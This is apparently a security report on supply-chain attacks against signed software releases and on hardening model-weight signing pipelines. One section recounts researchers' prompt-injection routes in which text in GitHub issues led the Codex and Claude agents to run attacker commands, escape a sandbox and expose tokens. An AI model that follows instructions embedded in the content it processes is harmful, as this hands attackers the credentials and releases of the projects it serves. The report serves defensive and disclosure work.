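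Removing the packages took longer because npm does not let a project withdraw a version that other packages depend on. For nearly all the affected packages, TanStack could only post a warning and wait for npm's staff to remove them. By 21:00 the maintainers had checked all 295 of TanStack's packages, and by 21:30 they had found the route through the cache and emptied the caches of every TanStack repository. They later turned caching off and removed the dangerous trigger, according to heise online's *After cyberattacks*.

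### The spread to AI developers' packages

The malware was a worm known as Mini Shai-Hulud. When someone installed an infected package, the worm collected the credentials on that machine and used them to publish infected versions of the victim's packages. SLSA counts more than 170 affected packages in all.

Whether an infected package had a valid attestation depended on where the worm was running. In a CI job with the right permission, it could obtain an identity token and sign as the workflow. A developer's laptop has no workflow identity, so the worm could look for a stored npm token instead, preferably one exempt from two-factor login, as Kurmi describes.

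Mistral AI, a French developer of language models, traced its infection to a developer's device and found no effect on its infrastructure. Its advisory (Mistral, 2026) lists nine malicious versions of three npm packages and one of the Python package `mistralai`. Programmers use these packages to call Mistral's models, and they contain no weights. The npm versions were online from 22:45 UTC on 11 May to 01:53 the next morning, according to the vulnerability database of CIRCL, a security centre in Luxembourg. They did no harm because the malware looked for its main file under the wrong name, but the Python version, 2.4.6, stole credentials from Linux machines when a program imported it.

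The Python release almost certainly had no attestation from Mistral's release workflow. GitLab's *Malicious dropper in mistralai 2.4.6 PyPI package* (2026) states that the repository has no tag, commit or workflow run for that version, and that the upload bypassed the project's usual trusted publishing. Mistral does not say whether the npm versions carried attestations. An infected laptop suggests a stolen npm token, which would make attestations from the company's workflow unlikely, but the public statements do not confirm this.

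The attack on Guardrails AI, whose Python framework checks the output of language models, also used stolen secrets. According to Gurucul's *Malicious Payload Delivery Discovered in Guardrails-AI PyPI Package*, which summarises the project's own advisory, someone stole an employee's GitHub access token and used it to start workflows in several of the organisation's repositories. This exposed deployment secrets, which the attacker used to publish version 0.10.1 on 11 May. The account gives no indication that the release had an attestation. Earlier in the year, an attacker had similarly used an exposed API token to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models (PyPI, 2026).

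If installers had required an attestation from each project's usual release workflow, they would probably have rejected the malicious Mistral and Guardrails AI Python packages, but they would have accepted all 84 malicious TanStack versions.

The worm infected the devices of two OpenAI employees and took a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories. These repositories held the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps for macOS, Windows, iOS and Android. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports no misuse of the certificates and no unauthorised changes to its software, but the company replaced the certificates anyway.

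That took a month because revoking the old certificate at once could have stopped macOS from opening newly downloaded copies of existing apps. OpenAI gave users until 12 June to update. It could wait because it had blocked new notarization, a separate check that macOS requires, for anything signed with the old certificate. The episode concerns apps, not model weights, but it illustrates a drawback of the alternative to keyless signing. OpenAI had to re-sign and re-release all its apps, even though nobody is known to have signed anything with the exposed certificates.

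### Red Hat: the right file name on the wrong branch

On 1 June an attacker published malicious versions of 32 npm packages under Red Hat's `@redhat-cloud-services` name. Microsoft (2026) counted more than 90 malicious versions. The packages are parts of the web interface for Red Hat's Hybrid Cloud Console. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) attributes the attack to a compromised GitHub account used to push unauthorised commits. Red Hat released no version of the console during the attack and told customers they did not need to act.

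The attacker had write access to the repositories and so did not need to poison a cache. According to the reconstruction in Boost Security's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026), the attacker pushed new branches, each containing a release workflow the attacker had written, and deleted them within about a minute. By then GitHub had started the workflows, which requested identity tokens and published to npm. The attacker did not change the main branch, which was protected against direct pushes.

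npm accepted the packages because it compares the repository and the workflow's filename with the project's settings, but not the branch. The attacker had given the counterfeit workflow the same filename as the real one in each repository, down to the difference between `ci.yml` and `ci.yaml`.

The attestations recorded all this accurately. The one for version 3.6.1 of the `types` package includes the branch name `oidc-61fff775`, a branch that existed for about a second. npm has deleted the package, but the entry remains in Sigstore's log. Anyone who had compared that branch with the project's usual release branch could have rejected the package.

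The model-signing tool is stricter than npm here. It compares a signing identity that includes the branch, so it would have rejected a model signed this way.

getcommit.dev's *32 Red Hat Packages Had Valid Provenance. All 32 Were Compromised* instead says the attacker started Red Hat's existing pipeline, and Microsoft likewise refers to the legitimate publishing workflow. If so, checking the branch might not have helped. Boost Security's version is better supported, because the branch name in the attestation matches a branch in GitHub's activity records. Boost Security marks some of its conclusions as unconfirmed. It infers that Red Hat had not required a GitHub environment for publishing, because releases from arbitrary branches succeeded, and it suspects but cannot show that the attacker took the account's credentials from a developer's infected computer.

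The article also quotes Khan's view that trusted publishing "just turns GitHub PATs [personal access tokens] into the new npm token". That is a fair description of this case, because a thief with only the GitHub credential could publish to npm and get a valid attestation.

Evicting the attacker was slow. The compromised account made its first malicious push at 10:53 UTC and was still pushing at 20:24. Boost Security thinks Red Hat was probably revoking credentials during this time, and that the attacker may have held several. Microsoft found that the malware planted a decoy token and could erase the user's home directory if someone revoked that token, so getcommit.dev advises victims to remove the malware before revoking anything. That delay is a problem for keyless signing, where revoking access is the main way to stop an attacker from signing.

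### AsyncAPI: malicious code in the release branch

AsyncAPI maintains a standard for describing systems that exchange messages, along with tools that use it. On 14 July an attacker flooded one of its repositories with spam pull requests and hid a malicious one among them. At 05:16 UTC a workflow with the `pull_request_target` trigger ran the attacker's code and exposed the project bot's access token. A contributor had already submitted a fix for this workflow, but nobody had merged it.

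The bot had administrator rights across the organisation, and the rules protecting the release branches did not apply to administrators. The attacker used the bot's token to push malicious code directly to release branches in two repositories. The projects' normal release workflows then ran automatically and published five malicious versions to npm with valid provenance, according to AsyncAPI's postmortem.

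In the TanStack and Ultralytics attacks, the malicious code was in the package but not in the project's main source code, so comparing the two would have exposed it. In the AsyncAPI attack, the packages matched their source because the attacker had put the code there. Someone would have had to spot it in the changes, and in one repository the attacker had put about 700 spaces before it to push it off the screen. The workflow and the commit recorded in the attestation were both genuine, so a user who checked the signing identity, including the branch, would have had no reason to refuse the packages.

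The maintainers had a chance to stop it. By 06:09 they had found the malicious pull request and knew which flaw it exploited, but they did not revoke the bot's token until 08:40. All five releases went out between 07:10 and 08:30, so revoking the token at 06:09 would probably have prevented them. (AsyncAPI gives the exposure as exactly 4 hours and 20 minutes, counted from the malicious push at 06:58. The packages themselves were on npm for at most 4 hours and 8 minutes.)

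### The dispute over SLSA levels

The first reports of the TanStack attack alarmed people partly because of a label. Kurmi wrote that the malicious packages carried valid "SLSA Build Level 3" attestations, and other reports described them in the same way. SLSA stands for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts. At Level 2, a project builds its software on a hosted service and the provenance is authenticated, so a user can link the package to its source repository and build system. Level 3 adds isolation. The service has to guarantee that:

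- one build cannot plant false entries in a cache that another build uses;
- a build cannot reach the service's secrets, such as the key that signs provenance;
- a build cannot leave anything behind that affects the next one.

The SLSA project replied that the attestations were genuine but that npm's provenance meets only SLSA Level 2. It argued that the TanStack attack broke all three guarantees that Level 3 requires, and that the packages' build system therefore could not have been a Level 3 builder.

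SLSA is right that the build did not meet Level 3. It has an interest in defending its own standard, but the requirements are specific enough to check. In May 2026 GitHub let a workflow that any outsider could start write to a cache that the release job later restored, which is enough to rule out Level 3. The part of the attestation that Kurmi reproduces identifies the format and the builder but not the level, because the level is a property of the builder.

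The second guarantee is more debatable because keyless signing has no long-lived key for a build to access. But any step in the job can request an identity token, which for a few minutes serves the same purpose as a key. If SLSA's interpretation is correct, a job that converts a model's weights and then signs them falls short of Level 3 for the same reason.

The other criticism was that provenance had failed. getcommit.dev argues that provenance "follows the pipeline, not the intent behind it", and that anyone who checked the Red Hat packages would have seen a green tick. A check that only looks for a valid attestation would have passed them, but the attestations contained the evidence needed to reject them. SLSA Level 2 provenance also still serves its intended purpose, because an impostor who uploads a lookalike package can't produce an attestation from the real project's repository. Kurmi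 made a similar distinction in the article that used the Level 3 label, writing that provenance confirms which pipeline produced a package but not whether that pipeline behaved as intended.

getcommit.dev has a product to promote, a tool that scores packages on their history and maintainers. It concedes that the compromised packages scored well on that too.

### Where a Level 3 builder would have helped

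SLSA's claim that a true Level 3 builder would have blocked the route used to attack TanStack is correct almost by definition, because Level 3 forbids cache poisoning. TanStack judged that the attack needed all three of the weaknesses it exploited, including the one that allowed cache poisoning.

It is unclear whether TanStack could easily have had such a builder in May 2026. According to SLSA, a project on GitHub currently reaches Level 3 by calling a shared reusable workflow instead of writing its own. This can keep the identity token away from the build steps. But if the shared workflow had restored TanStack's package cache, it would probably have run the poisoned code and then signed the altered packages. To be safe, it would have had to build without that cache.

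SLSA also points out that a shared workflow moves trust to whoever controls it. An attacker who took over a popular workflow could affect every project that called it.

Level 3 would have done less for the other two projects. The last two columns of this table are inferences from how each attack worked:

| Attack | What the attacker controlled | Check of exact workflow and branch | Level 3 builder |
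|---|---|---|---|
| TanStack | Code in the release job, through a poisoned cache | Accepts the release | Blocks the attack |
| Red Hat | A counterfeit workflow on a temporary branch | Rejects the release | Runs the counterfeit workflow as written |
| AsyncAPI | The source code on the release branches | Accepts the release | Builds the malicious source faithfully |

SLSA acknowledges that isolation does not ensure that the source code or build configuration is well-intentioned, and that a dangerous trigger such as TanStack's is outside the standard's scope. Once an attacker's code is running inside a trusted workflow, it says, "No amount of policy on the resulting attestation recovers from that". No SLSA level verifies that the code that ran was what the publisher meant to run.

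Version 1.2 of the SLSA standard has a separate track for source code, which records whether a change was reviewed and whether branch protection was active. A user who required such a record could have refused the AsyncAPI releases, because the attacker pushed the code without review. SLSA also suggests that independent parties rebuild packages from source and compare the results. This would have exposed the TanStack packages, if their builds were reproducible, but not AsyncAPI's. Rebuilding is poorly suited to model weights, because training a large model again is very expensive and usually doesn't produce identical numbers.

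### No known case involving model weights

None of the affected projects reported that an attacker had signed model weights with its identity, and no such case is publicly known from the earlier attacks. The AI companies affected by the May attack lost control of client libraries or app certificates.

This is weak evidence that such an attack is difficult. Few large publishers sign their weights keylessly, so attackers have had few targets. The worm's makers also wanted credentials, which a package can steal as soon as someone installs or imports it. Altered weights would be a slow and uncertain way to get them.

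A malicious model release with a valid signature could also have gone unnoticed. Researchers spotted the TanStack packages quickly because security companies scan new npm releases for suspicious code, and these contained an unexplained 2.3 MB script. Altered model weights contain no comparable clue for a scanner to find. Unless the publisher was monitoring the transparency log, it might never learn that someone else had signed a model in its name.

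## Demonstrations by researchers and surveys of workflows

Security researchers have broken into several release pipelines to report the weaknesses, usually for a reward from the project's owner. Unlike most attackers, they publish their routes step by step. But they have a reason to stress the worst outcome, because they earn more for a route to a malicious release than for one that stops at a test job. Khan, who has reported many such flaws, advises others to escalate as far as a reward program's rules allow. Their accounts therefore mix steps the researchers carried out with steps they only argued would work.

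### From a bug report to the Codex release

Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, a program in which a language model writes and runs code. Developers download its npm package, `@openai/codex`, millions of times a month. *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026), by two researchers at the security company Depi, describes how an attacker could backdoor that package by starting from an issue, a bug report or request that anyone with a GitHub account can post.

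OpenAI's repository had a workflow that passed each new issue to Codex and asked it to suggest labels. The issue's title and text went straight into the model's instructions, and the settings let any user start the workflow. An attacker could therefore write commands into an issue and try to get the model to follow them, a technique known as prompt injection. Antipov (2026), in *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента*, a Russian news report, sets out the route:

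1. The text of the issue gets Codex to run the attacker's commands on the runner.
2. The commands escape the sandbox, the restrictions that keep the agent away from the network and other programs, through a debugging channel.
3. They read two credentials from the runner's memory: the job's `GITHUB_TOKEN` and the token that gives access to the build cache.
4. The attacker poisons the cache of a more privileged build workflow, which runs a planted file during its tests.
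5. The attacker creates a fake Codex release. When a maintainer deletes it, the deletion starts a workflow that the attacker has prepared. That workflow can request an identity token, which npm's trusted publishing would accept.

According to Antipov, Depi ran the commands and extracted the tokens in its own test environment, but did not show that it could publish a malicious Codex version. Depi tested the sandbox escape with a setting that let the agent write files, whereas OpenAI's public configuration was read-only. In June 2026, GitHub also restricted cache writes by workflows that outsiders can start, so step 4 depends on the particular workflow's permissions.

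Worty and Madder nevertheless write that they gained control over the real package's publishing pipeline. If Antipov's account is right, that claim is too strong. They showed that text from an outsider could be used to obtain credentials on a runner configured much like OpenAI's, and gave a plausible argument that the real pipeline could be controlled the same way.

OpenAI fixed the configuration so that the labelling workflow now sends the issue to a model that has no tools for running commands, which removes the first step. OpenAI initially paid $1,000 and was still assessing the final amount in mid-November. Nobody has found evidence of an infected Codex package.

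Many projects now give outsiders' text to a model in this way. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) identified 1,035 AI-assisted actions and found 14,174 workflow files that call them, in 10,851 repositories. These figures measure how widely the actions are used. A project is exposed only if outsiders can supply the text and the model can do something harmful with it.

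### Cline, where somebody else finished the route

Khan had described a similar route months earlier in *Clinejection* (2026). Cline is an open-source coding tool with about five million installs. In December 2025 its maintainers added a workflow in which Anthropic's Claude answered new issues and could run commands. In a copy of the repository, Khan put instructions in an issue's title and got Claude to run his code in every attempt. He did not try this on Cline itself. He argued, but did not demonstrate, that an attacker could then poison the cache and steal the publishing tokens from the nightly release job.

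Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and tried three more times to reach the company. Cline removed the workflow only on 9 February, the day Khan published his findings. On 17 February an unknown person used a stolen npm token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. Cline had meant to revoke that token but deleted the wrong one. A script added to that version installed another program, OpenClaw, and left Cline's own code unchanged.

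Nobody has established that the intruder came in through the issue workflow, though Khan found signs of cache poisoning in the nightly runs from 31 January onward. The intruder used a stored token, so the case did not test keyless signing. It does show that the label "only argued" can become outdated.

Unlike the production release job, the nightly job used the cache, and its tokens could also publish production versions. A lab that signs test releases under the same identity as its production releases would have the same problem.

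### Angular, through a workflow with no secrets

Angular is Google's framework for building web applications. Khan's *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular* (2026) begins in a separate repository that holds the Angular team's development tools. On 10 December 2025, somebody added a test workflow that ran on the `pull_request_target` trigger and printed details of each pull request, including the name of the outsider's branch, in a shell script. The job had read-only permissions and no secrets, so running code in it looked useless to an attacker.

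Khan used it to replace entries in the live Angular project's shared cache. A cache entry normally can't be overwritten, but since November 2025 GitHub had deleted the least recently used entries as soon as a repository's cache passed 10 GB. Khan filled the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the genuine entries, then saved altered ones under the same labels. The next day, a scheduled job that updates Angular's dependencies restored one of the altered entries and sent Khan the access token of the team's bot, angular-robot.

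The token could not write to the main Angular repository, so Khan argued the rest of the attack rather than demonstrating it. The bot regularly proposes updates to the commit hashes of pinned actions. An attacker could wait until a maintainer approved such a proposal, then use the stolen token to swap in the hash of a malicious commit. For most accounts, a change like this cancels the approval, but Angular had exempted the bot. Once a maintainer merged the proposal, the malicious action could steal a key with administrator rights over the repository, which would let the attacker change the main branch.

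Pinning to a commit hash would not have stopped this attack, because the attacker would have supplied the hash. The attack depends on a maintainer missing the switch, which seems likely enough, since few people look up a 40-character hash before merging a routine update.

Google disabled the workflow on 12 December, a day after the report, and later paid $31,337, classing the flaw as a supply-chain compromise. The award shows that Google found the unperformed steps credible. Live testing can disrupt the project being tested. In 2024, Khan stopped an earlier attempt on Angular after it broke the project's CI pipeline.

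### PyTorch's own machines, 2023

An older demonstration, the best known against a machine-learning project, targeted PyTorch, a widely used library for building and training models. John Stawinski and Khan broke into its pipeline in August 2023, and Stawinski published an account on 11 January 2024 (date from Wiz's *pytorch github misconfiguration*, 2024). Khan had previously found a way into the system that produces GitHub's standard runner images, for which GitHub paid him $20,000. His *One Supply Chain Attack to Rule Them All* (2023) argues that an attacker could very probably have planted code in all of those images.

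PyTorch ran some of its tests on self-hosted runners that kept their state between jobs. GitHub's default setting required a maintainer's approval only for workflows from first-time contributors. Stawinski and Khan therefore fixed a typo in the documentation, and once PyTorch had accepted the fix, they could run workflows without approval. They then used a second pull request, marked as a draft to avoid notifying anyone, to install a program on three of the runners, where it remained after the job ended.

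From there they waited for PyTorch's own jobs and copied a `GITHUB_TOKEN` with write access. They deleted the logs of their runs and added Stawinski's name to the title of the 2.0.1 release to prove they could edit it. They also stole two bot tokens with access to more than 93 repositories, and cloud keys with write access to the storage holding PyTorch releases. They had the access to replace a release file but did not do so, and they did not change the main branch.

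Meta, which handled the report, considered the problem mitigated by mid-October and paid $5,500. PyTorch added other controls instead of requiring approval for every outsider's workflow, and Stawinski doubted that those controls were enough.

This demonstration came closest to replacing a real release. Its target was a library rather than model weights, but a lab may well sign weights on the same kind of runner.

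Carta (2025), in *We Hacked the npm Supply Chain of 36 Million Weekly Installs*, describes a more cautious test. Carta's team, which makes Depi, worked with Khan on cross-fetch, a JavaScript package with 20 million weekly downloads. They copied the repository, gave the copy a dummy npm token, and carried out the full attack on it, from a pull request through a poisoned cache to the theft of the token. The table separates what the researchers did in each case from what they argued.

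| Project | Starting point | Done on the live project | Done only in a copy or test setup | Only argued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Pull request, after a typo fix | Occupied runners, stole tokens and cloud keys, edited a release title | Nothing | Replacing a release, changing the main branch |
| cross-fetch | Pull request | Nothing | Stole a dummy token from the release job | Publishing a malicious version |
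| Angular | Branch name | Poisoned the cache, stole the bot's token | Nothing | Altering an approved update, changing the main branch |
| Cline | Issue title | Nothing | Got the AI agent to run code | Poisoning the cache, stealing publishing tokens |
| Codex | Issue text | Nothing | Escaped the sandbox, took tokens from memory | Publishing through the release workflow |

None of the researchers reported signing a file under a project's identity. A demonstration proves that someone could get as far as the researchers did in that project at that time. Readers can't infer from it how many other projects are open to the same attack, and these researchers chose their targets after automated searches had flagged a weakness.

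### Counting weaknesses in Python projects

Nesbitt's 2026 study of GitHub Actions in Python packages is the broadest recent count. Nesbitt tried to download every GitHub repository linked from a PyPI package, but about a fifth of the links no longer worked. Some 152,000 of the downloaded repositories had workflows. Between 9 and 11 May, Nesbitt scanned these with zizmor, a checker written by Woodruff that reports risky patterns in workflow files.

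| Pattern that zizmor reported | Repositories | Share of the 152,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A workflow with excessive permissions, typically because it sets no limits | 102,235 | 67% |
| An action called by a tag or branch that can move | 85,774 | 56% |
| Outside values pasted into a script | 21,166 | 14% |
| A privileged job that restores a cache others can write to | 15,371 | 10% |
| A trigger that runs with the project's own permissions | 7,025 | 5% |
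| Both the cache and the trigger patterns | 1,348 | 0.9% |

The most common pattern is the least directly connected to signing, because omitting the permissions setting never allows a job to request an identity token. An attacker would first have to use the job's write access to alter the release. The projects counted in the last row matter more for signing, because they have the combination that let an attacker into TanStack's release job.

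About 56,000 of the repositories publish with PyPI's standard action, and 22% of those had moved to trusted publishing. In the other 44,000 or so, an attacker would still find it easier to steal a stored upload token. Nesbitt also looked at which outside actions run in the same job as the publishing step. The most common, a tool that installs Python packages, appeared in 3,819 such jobs. In 90.5% of those jobs, the workflow referred to the tool by a name that can be repointed to different code, which is the practice the tj-actions attacker exploited.

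Nesbitt then checked how many of the 21,166 repositories with pasted values an outsider could really exploit:

- In 1,396, the value was one that an attacker controls.
- In 99 of those, the trigger also gave the job access to secrets.
- In ten of those, the job had both a token with write access and a stored PyPI credential.

Nesbitt is disclosing the ten privately. The drop from 21,166 to ten is a good reason not to quote the larger number as a count of vulnerable projects. But ten is too low, because the final test discards workflows that have no credential in the same job. It would have discarded Angular's test workflow, which had no write access and no secrets, yet Khan still reached the bot's token through the cache.

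A project can fail to act on an accurate warning from the checker. Zizmor flagged a line in the Python package elementary-data three weeks before an attacker exploited that line in April 2026. The malicious version was on PyPI ten minutes after the attacker posted a comment.

Nesbitt repeated the scan on PyPI's most important packages to see whether news of attacks had any effect. Reports of actions referenced by names that can be repointed to different code fell from 7,446 on 6 April to 6,320 on 28 April, a period with two well-publicised compromises, then rose slightly to 6,406 by 11 May. A year after the attack on tj-actions/changed-files, 336 packages still referenced that action by such a name.

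### How much a scan can prove

Nesbitt describes the figures as an upper limit on what attackers can exploit, because zizmor reads only workflow files. It doesn't check repository settings that may block an attack, such as a read-only default or a required reviewer. But the scan missed the stored token of Mistral's Python package, because the upload step was in a shared workflow in another repository. It also wouldn't find a flaw in the registry, such as the naming flaw in npm's trusted publishing that Adebayo (2026) reports in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*.

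Fares, Gamage and Baudry (2026) measured both kinds of error in *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows*. They ran nine checkers on 2,722 workflows from the public repositories of large technology companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA. The results differed widely for the same files. One checker reported 5 cases of text that could inject commands, while zizmor reported 1,778.

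The researchers then inspected 54 of the workflows by hand and compared their findings with the checkers' reports. Across seven types of weakness, fewer than one in four of zizmor's reports matched a confirmed weakness (precision 0.23), and it found about three in five of the confirmed weaknesses (recall 0.59). A rival checker, poutine, was right more often (precision 0.57) but found only 11% of the confirmed weaknesses.

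These rates can't be used directly to correct Nesbitt's figures, because Fares and colleagues used a version of zizmor from June 2025 and chose the 54 workflows for variety, so the sample isn't representative. For movable action names, however, zizmor undercounted. Every case it reported was real, but it found only 14% of the real cases, which suggests that Nesbitt's 56% may be too low.

Crashes are a minor problem by comparison. Trail of Bits tested zizmor on 41,253 workflows for *We hardened zizmor's GitHub Actions static analyzer*, and the program failed on 45. The maintainers have since fixed many of the causes.

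Smaller academic studies had similar findings on permissions. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows*, the 2025 study that found little pinning, also found that 71.2% of workflows declared no permissions. It treats these workflows as having full write access by default, but Nesbitt notes that GitHub changed the default for repositories created since February 2023.

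Overall compliance scores are much less reliable. The 2025 study found average compliance with good practice of 0.72, with Java projects slightly higher. *How Compliant Are GitHub Actions Workflows?* (Abrokwah and Ghaleb, 2026) used four language models to check 95 Java workflows against a list and found 28% compliance overall and 4% for permission controls. The models reached only fair agreement, especially on security questions. The two studies covered similar projects, so the large gap between their scores probably comes from the checklists and the judges.

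In *Action Required*, the largest of the academic studies, presented in February 2026, Kubo, Kanei and colleagues analysed 338,812 public repositories and found that few followed GitHub's security advice. They also surveyed 102 developers, whose main obstacles were not knowing about the practices, misunderstanding them, and worrying about the work involved.

### Machine-learning repositories

None of these studies gives separate security rates for machine-learning projects, though Nesbitt's sample includes many of them because most machine-learning software is written in Python.

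*Characterizing and Predicting the Longest CI Builds in Machine Learning Projects* (2026) reports that 1,009 of 2,705 machine-learning repositories active in 2025, or 37%, had GitHub Actions workflows. The other 63% can't have a signing identity stolen through a GitHub workflow, though some may use another CI service. The study was about slow builds, so it did not examine whether the workflows were safe or whether any released a model.

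The best available estimate for a lab that releases weights from GitHub is therefore the rate for Python projects in general. It could be too high or too low, because large labs have security teams but research code often comes from people who don't expect anyone to attack it.

### What Sigstore's users say about the login

For *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing*, Kalu, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 security practitioners about how easy signing tools are to use. The participants worked at 13 companies, most of which used Sigstore. Four named signing in through an identity provider as an advantage, mainly because they don't have to create, distribute or track keys.

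Participants listed mostly practical difficulties: limits on the number of signatures, thin documentation, and a public log that might reveal private work. Nothing they listed concerned a stolen account or a compromised identity provider. One participant objected to Fulcio and was looking at OpenPubkey, which ties signatures directly to the identity provider's token. Switching would remove one party that users have to trust, but they would depend just as much on the login.

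At least one participant had apparently considered the risk of a compromised account. The study quotes a senior manager who praised signing with a GitHub identity. Schorlemmer and colleagues appear to have published the same remark in 2024, including the manager's exception for a compromised account, which the study leaves out.

Kalu and colleagues can't say how common any of these views are, because they recruited largely through personal contacts and recommendations, and a five-month follow-up survey produced seven usable responses. Practitioners didn't mention stolen accounts, but the questions were about using the tool, so this doesn't mean they think the risk is small. Only one participant mentioned the effort of monitoring the log, and three of the eight who used Rekor were still trying it out.

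## Hardening a model release pipeline

A release job usually builds a software package from source code in its own repository, but it receives model weights as finished files. A lab trains the model on its own cluster or rented machines, often for weeks, and someone then copies the weights to the CI pipeline. The release job's signature covers whatever files arrived. The signing certificate names a workflow and a commit, but a user can't trace the weights back to a training run from either.

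Outsiders can rarely check the training by repeating it, because the second run would produce different weights. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions matters. Suppose a machine keeps four significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 1,000, it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001. In training, thousands of processors add up their results in an order that can vary from run to run, and the differences grow with each step. A lab can force a fixed order, but that slows training and helps only someone with the same hardware and software.

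Converting a model to another file format is much easier to repeat than training it. Most conversions copy the same numbers into a new container, so two machines with the same version of the converter should produce identical files. A lab can therefore check a conversion by doing it twice. This check is a little less dependable for quantization, which rounds the weights to fewer bits to make the model smaller, because the rounding may differ between machines. For training, the best a lab can usually do is record the output before anyone else handles the files.

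### A worked pipeline for Heron

Suppose Example Lab's Heron model has 3 billion two-byte weights, or 6 GB. The lab keeps its converter and tests in `example-lab/heron`. It creates a second repository, `example-lab/heron-signing`, which contains one workflow, `sign.yml`, and which only a few people can write to. A GitHub cache belongs to one repository, so nothing that runs in `heron` can poison the cache of `heron-signing`.

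1. When training ends, a job on the cluster hashes the files and enters the hashes in a register. The cluster can add entries to the register, but nobody can change old ones, and the CI pipeline can only read it.
2. A job in `example-lab/heron` fetches the weights, checks them against the register, converts them to the published format and runs the tests. It has no permission to request an identity token.
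3. The training team repeats the conversion on a machine outside GitHub and enters the hashes of the converted files. A single hash of that list, the *release digest*, now stands for the whole folder.
4. A release engineer proposes a change to a small file, `release.json`, in the signing repository. It gives the release digest and the place where the converted files are stored. A colleague reviews and merges the change.
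5. The engineer starts `sign.yml` by hand. GitHub holds the job until a second person approves it. That person looks up the digest in the register, from their own computer, and compares it with `release.json`.
6. The job starts on a clean machine. It downloads the converted files, hashes them and stops if the digest is wrong. It then installs the model-signing tool from a list that gives the exact version and hash of every library, and signs. It restores no cache.
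7. The engineer verifies the signature on another computer, compares the signed hashes with the register, and uploads the model to the hub from an account that the workflow can't use.

The workflow file is short enough to review in a few minutes:

```yaml
on: workflow_dispatch            # a person starts it by hand
permissions: {}                  # no permissions by default
jobs:
  sign:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
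    environment: model-signing   # waits for a second person
    permissions:
      contents: read
      id-token: write
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@<full commit hash>
      - run: ./fetch-and-check.sh
      - run: pip install --require-hashes -r tools.txt
      - run: ./sign.sh
```

If a malicious library gets into the test job and changes some weights, the converted files no longer match the training team's copy, and the signing job stops at step 6. The comparison would not catch a malicious converter that both teams had installed, because both copies would contain the same change. For a plain format conversion, the lab can guard against this with a short separate script that reads both formats and confirms that every number is the same. For a quantized model, the script can only check that each number is close.

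The register does not protect against an attacker who altered the weights on the cluster before step 1 or poisoned the training data. Code running inside the signing job can also still request a token and sign anything, which is the reason to keep that job so small.

Heron is only 6 GB, but the largest models run to hundreds of gigabytes and may not fit on a standard GitHub runner. For a model that large, the lab can pay for a bigger hosted runner or use its own machine. If it uses its own, it should erase the machine after each job, because malware from one job can persist into the next.

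### Which certificate fields identify the workflow

| Certificate field | Value for Heron | Compared by `model_signing verify` |
|---|---|---|
| Signing identity | `https://github.com/example-lab/heron-signing/.github/workflows/sign.yml@refs/heads/main` | Yes |
| Issuer | `https://token.actions.githubusercontent.com` | Yes |
| Repository owner's ID | `123456` | No |
| Commit | `c07d52…` | No |
| Trigger | `workflow_dispatch` | No |
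| Runner type | `github-hosted` | No |
| Address of the run | Ends in the run's number | No |

The first two rows are the values Example Lab publishes for its users. The verify command rejects signatures from the test workflow, another branch or another repository because they carry a different signing identity.

The commit field is useful in this design because `release.json` is part of the commit. If the signing repository is public, anyone can open the commit, read the approved digest and compare it with the files they downloaded. Users could also check the owner's ID, which protects against someone re-registering an abandoned account name.

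The certificate doesn't record the second person's approval, because it has no field for the environment. If somebody deleted the `environment` line from `sign.yml` on the main branch, the job would run without approval and obtain a certificate with the same signing identity. PyPI can prevent this for packages by refusing tokens that don't specify the environment. Fulcio doesn't check this, so Example Lab has to protect the main branch as carefully as the environment.

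### Pins, permissions and approvals

Pinning every action to a full commit hash stops an attacker from changing a workflow's code by moving a tag. *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows* (Houwing, 2026) reports that GitHub dropped support for abbreviated hashes in 2021, so the hash must be written in full. Someone has to review each update to a pinned action. Pinning doesn't cover nested calls, downloaded scripts or a malicious commit that the team itself pins. Heron's signing workflow reduces these risks by calling only one action.

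A lab can enforce that choice with GitHub's list of allowed actions, which lets an administrator forbid all actions except the few the lab has reviewed. GitHub made this list available on every plan in February 2026 (GitHub, 2026).

Minimal permissions take little effort to set up. In `sign.yml`, the line `permissions: {}` removes all permissions, and each job is then granted only those it needs. Usually a run or two fails while someone works out which those are. In Heron's pipeline, only one job can request an identity token. Restricting permissions doesn't protect against a bad library in the signing job itself.

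A protected environment lets the lab require a second person to approve each release. The lab lists who may approve, bars people from approving runs they started, and admits only runs from the main branch. GitHub (2025) made environments available in private repositories on all plans in May 2025, though a lab should check that its plan includes required reviewers. Approving every release would have been a chore for TanStack, which published whenever a maintainer merged a fix, but a lab that releases a model every few months can spend ten minutes on each approval.

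Approval catches a wrong digest in `release.json` only if the approver compares it with the register, because the run page will look normal either way. GitHub also lets administrators bypass the approval unless the lab turns that option off. At AsyncAPI, the attacker got past the branch rules with a bot account that had administrator rights.

npm has built a similar pause into the registry. Under staged publishing, which GitHub introduced in May 2026, a workflow can submit a package version but a maintainer has to release it with a two-factor login. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* quotes a developer's explanation of why this helps even after a break-in: the attacker has to take over the workflow and then separately get through a maintainer's login. Heron's manual upload in step 7 has the same effect. Staged publishing is optional,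 and the approver still has to notice that the contents are bad.

### A shared signing workflow

A lab with many models can write one reusable signing workflow that all its release pipelines call, rather than keep a separate signing repository for each model. The signing steps then run in their own job on a clean machine, and the people who maintain each model can't edit them.

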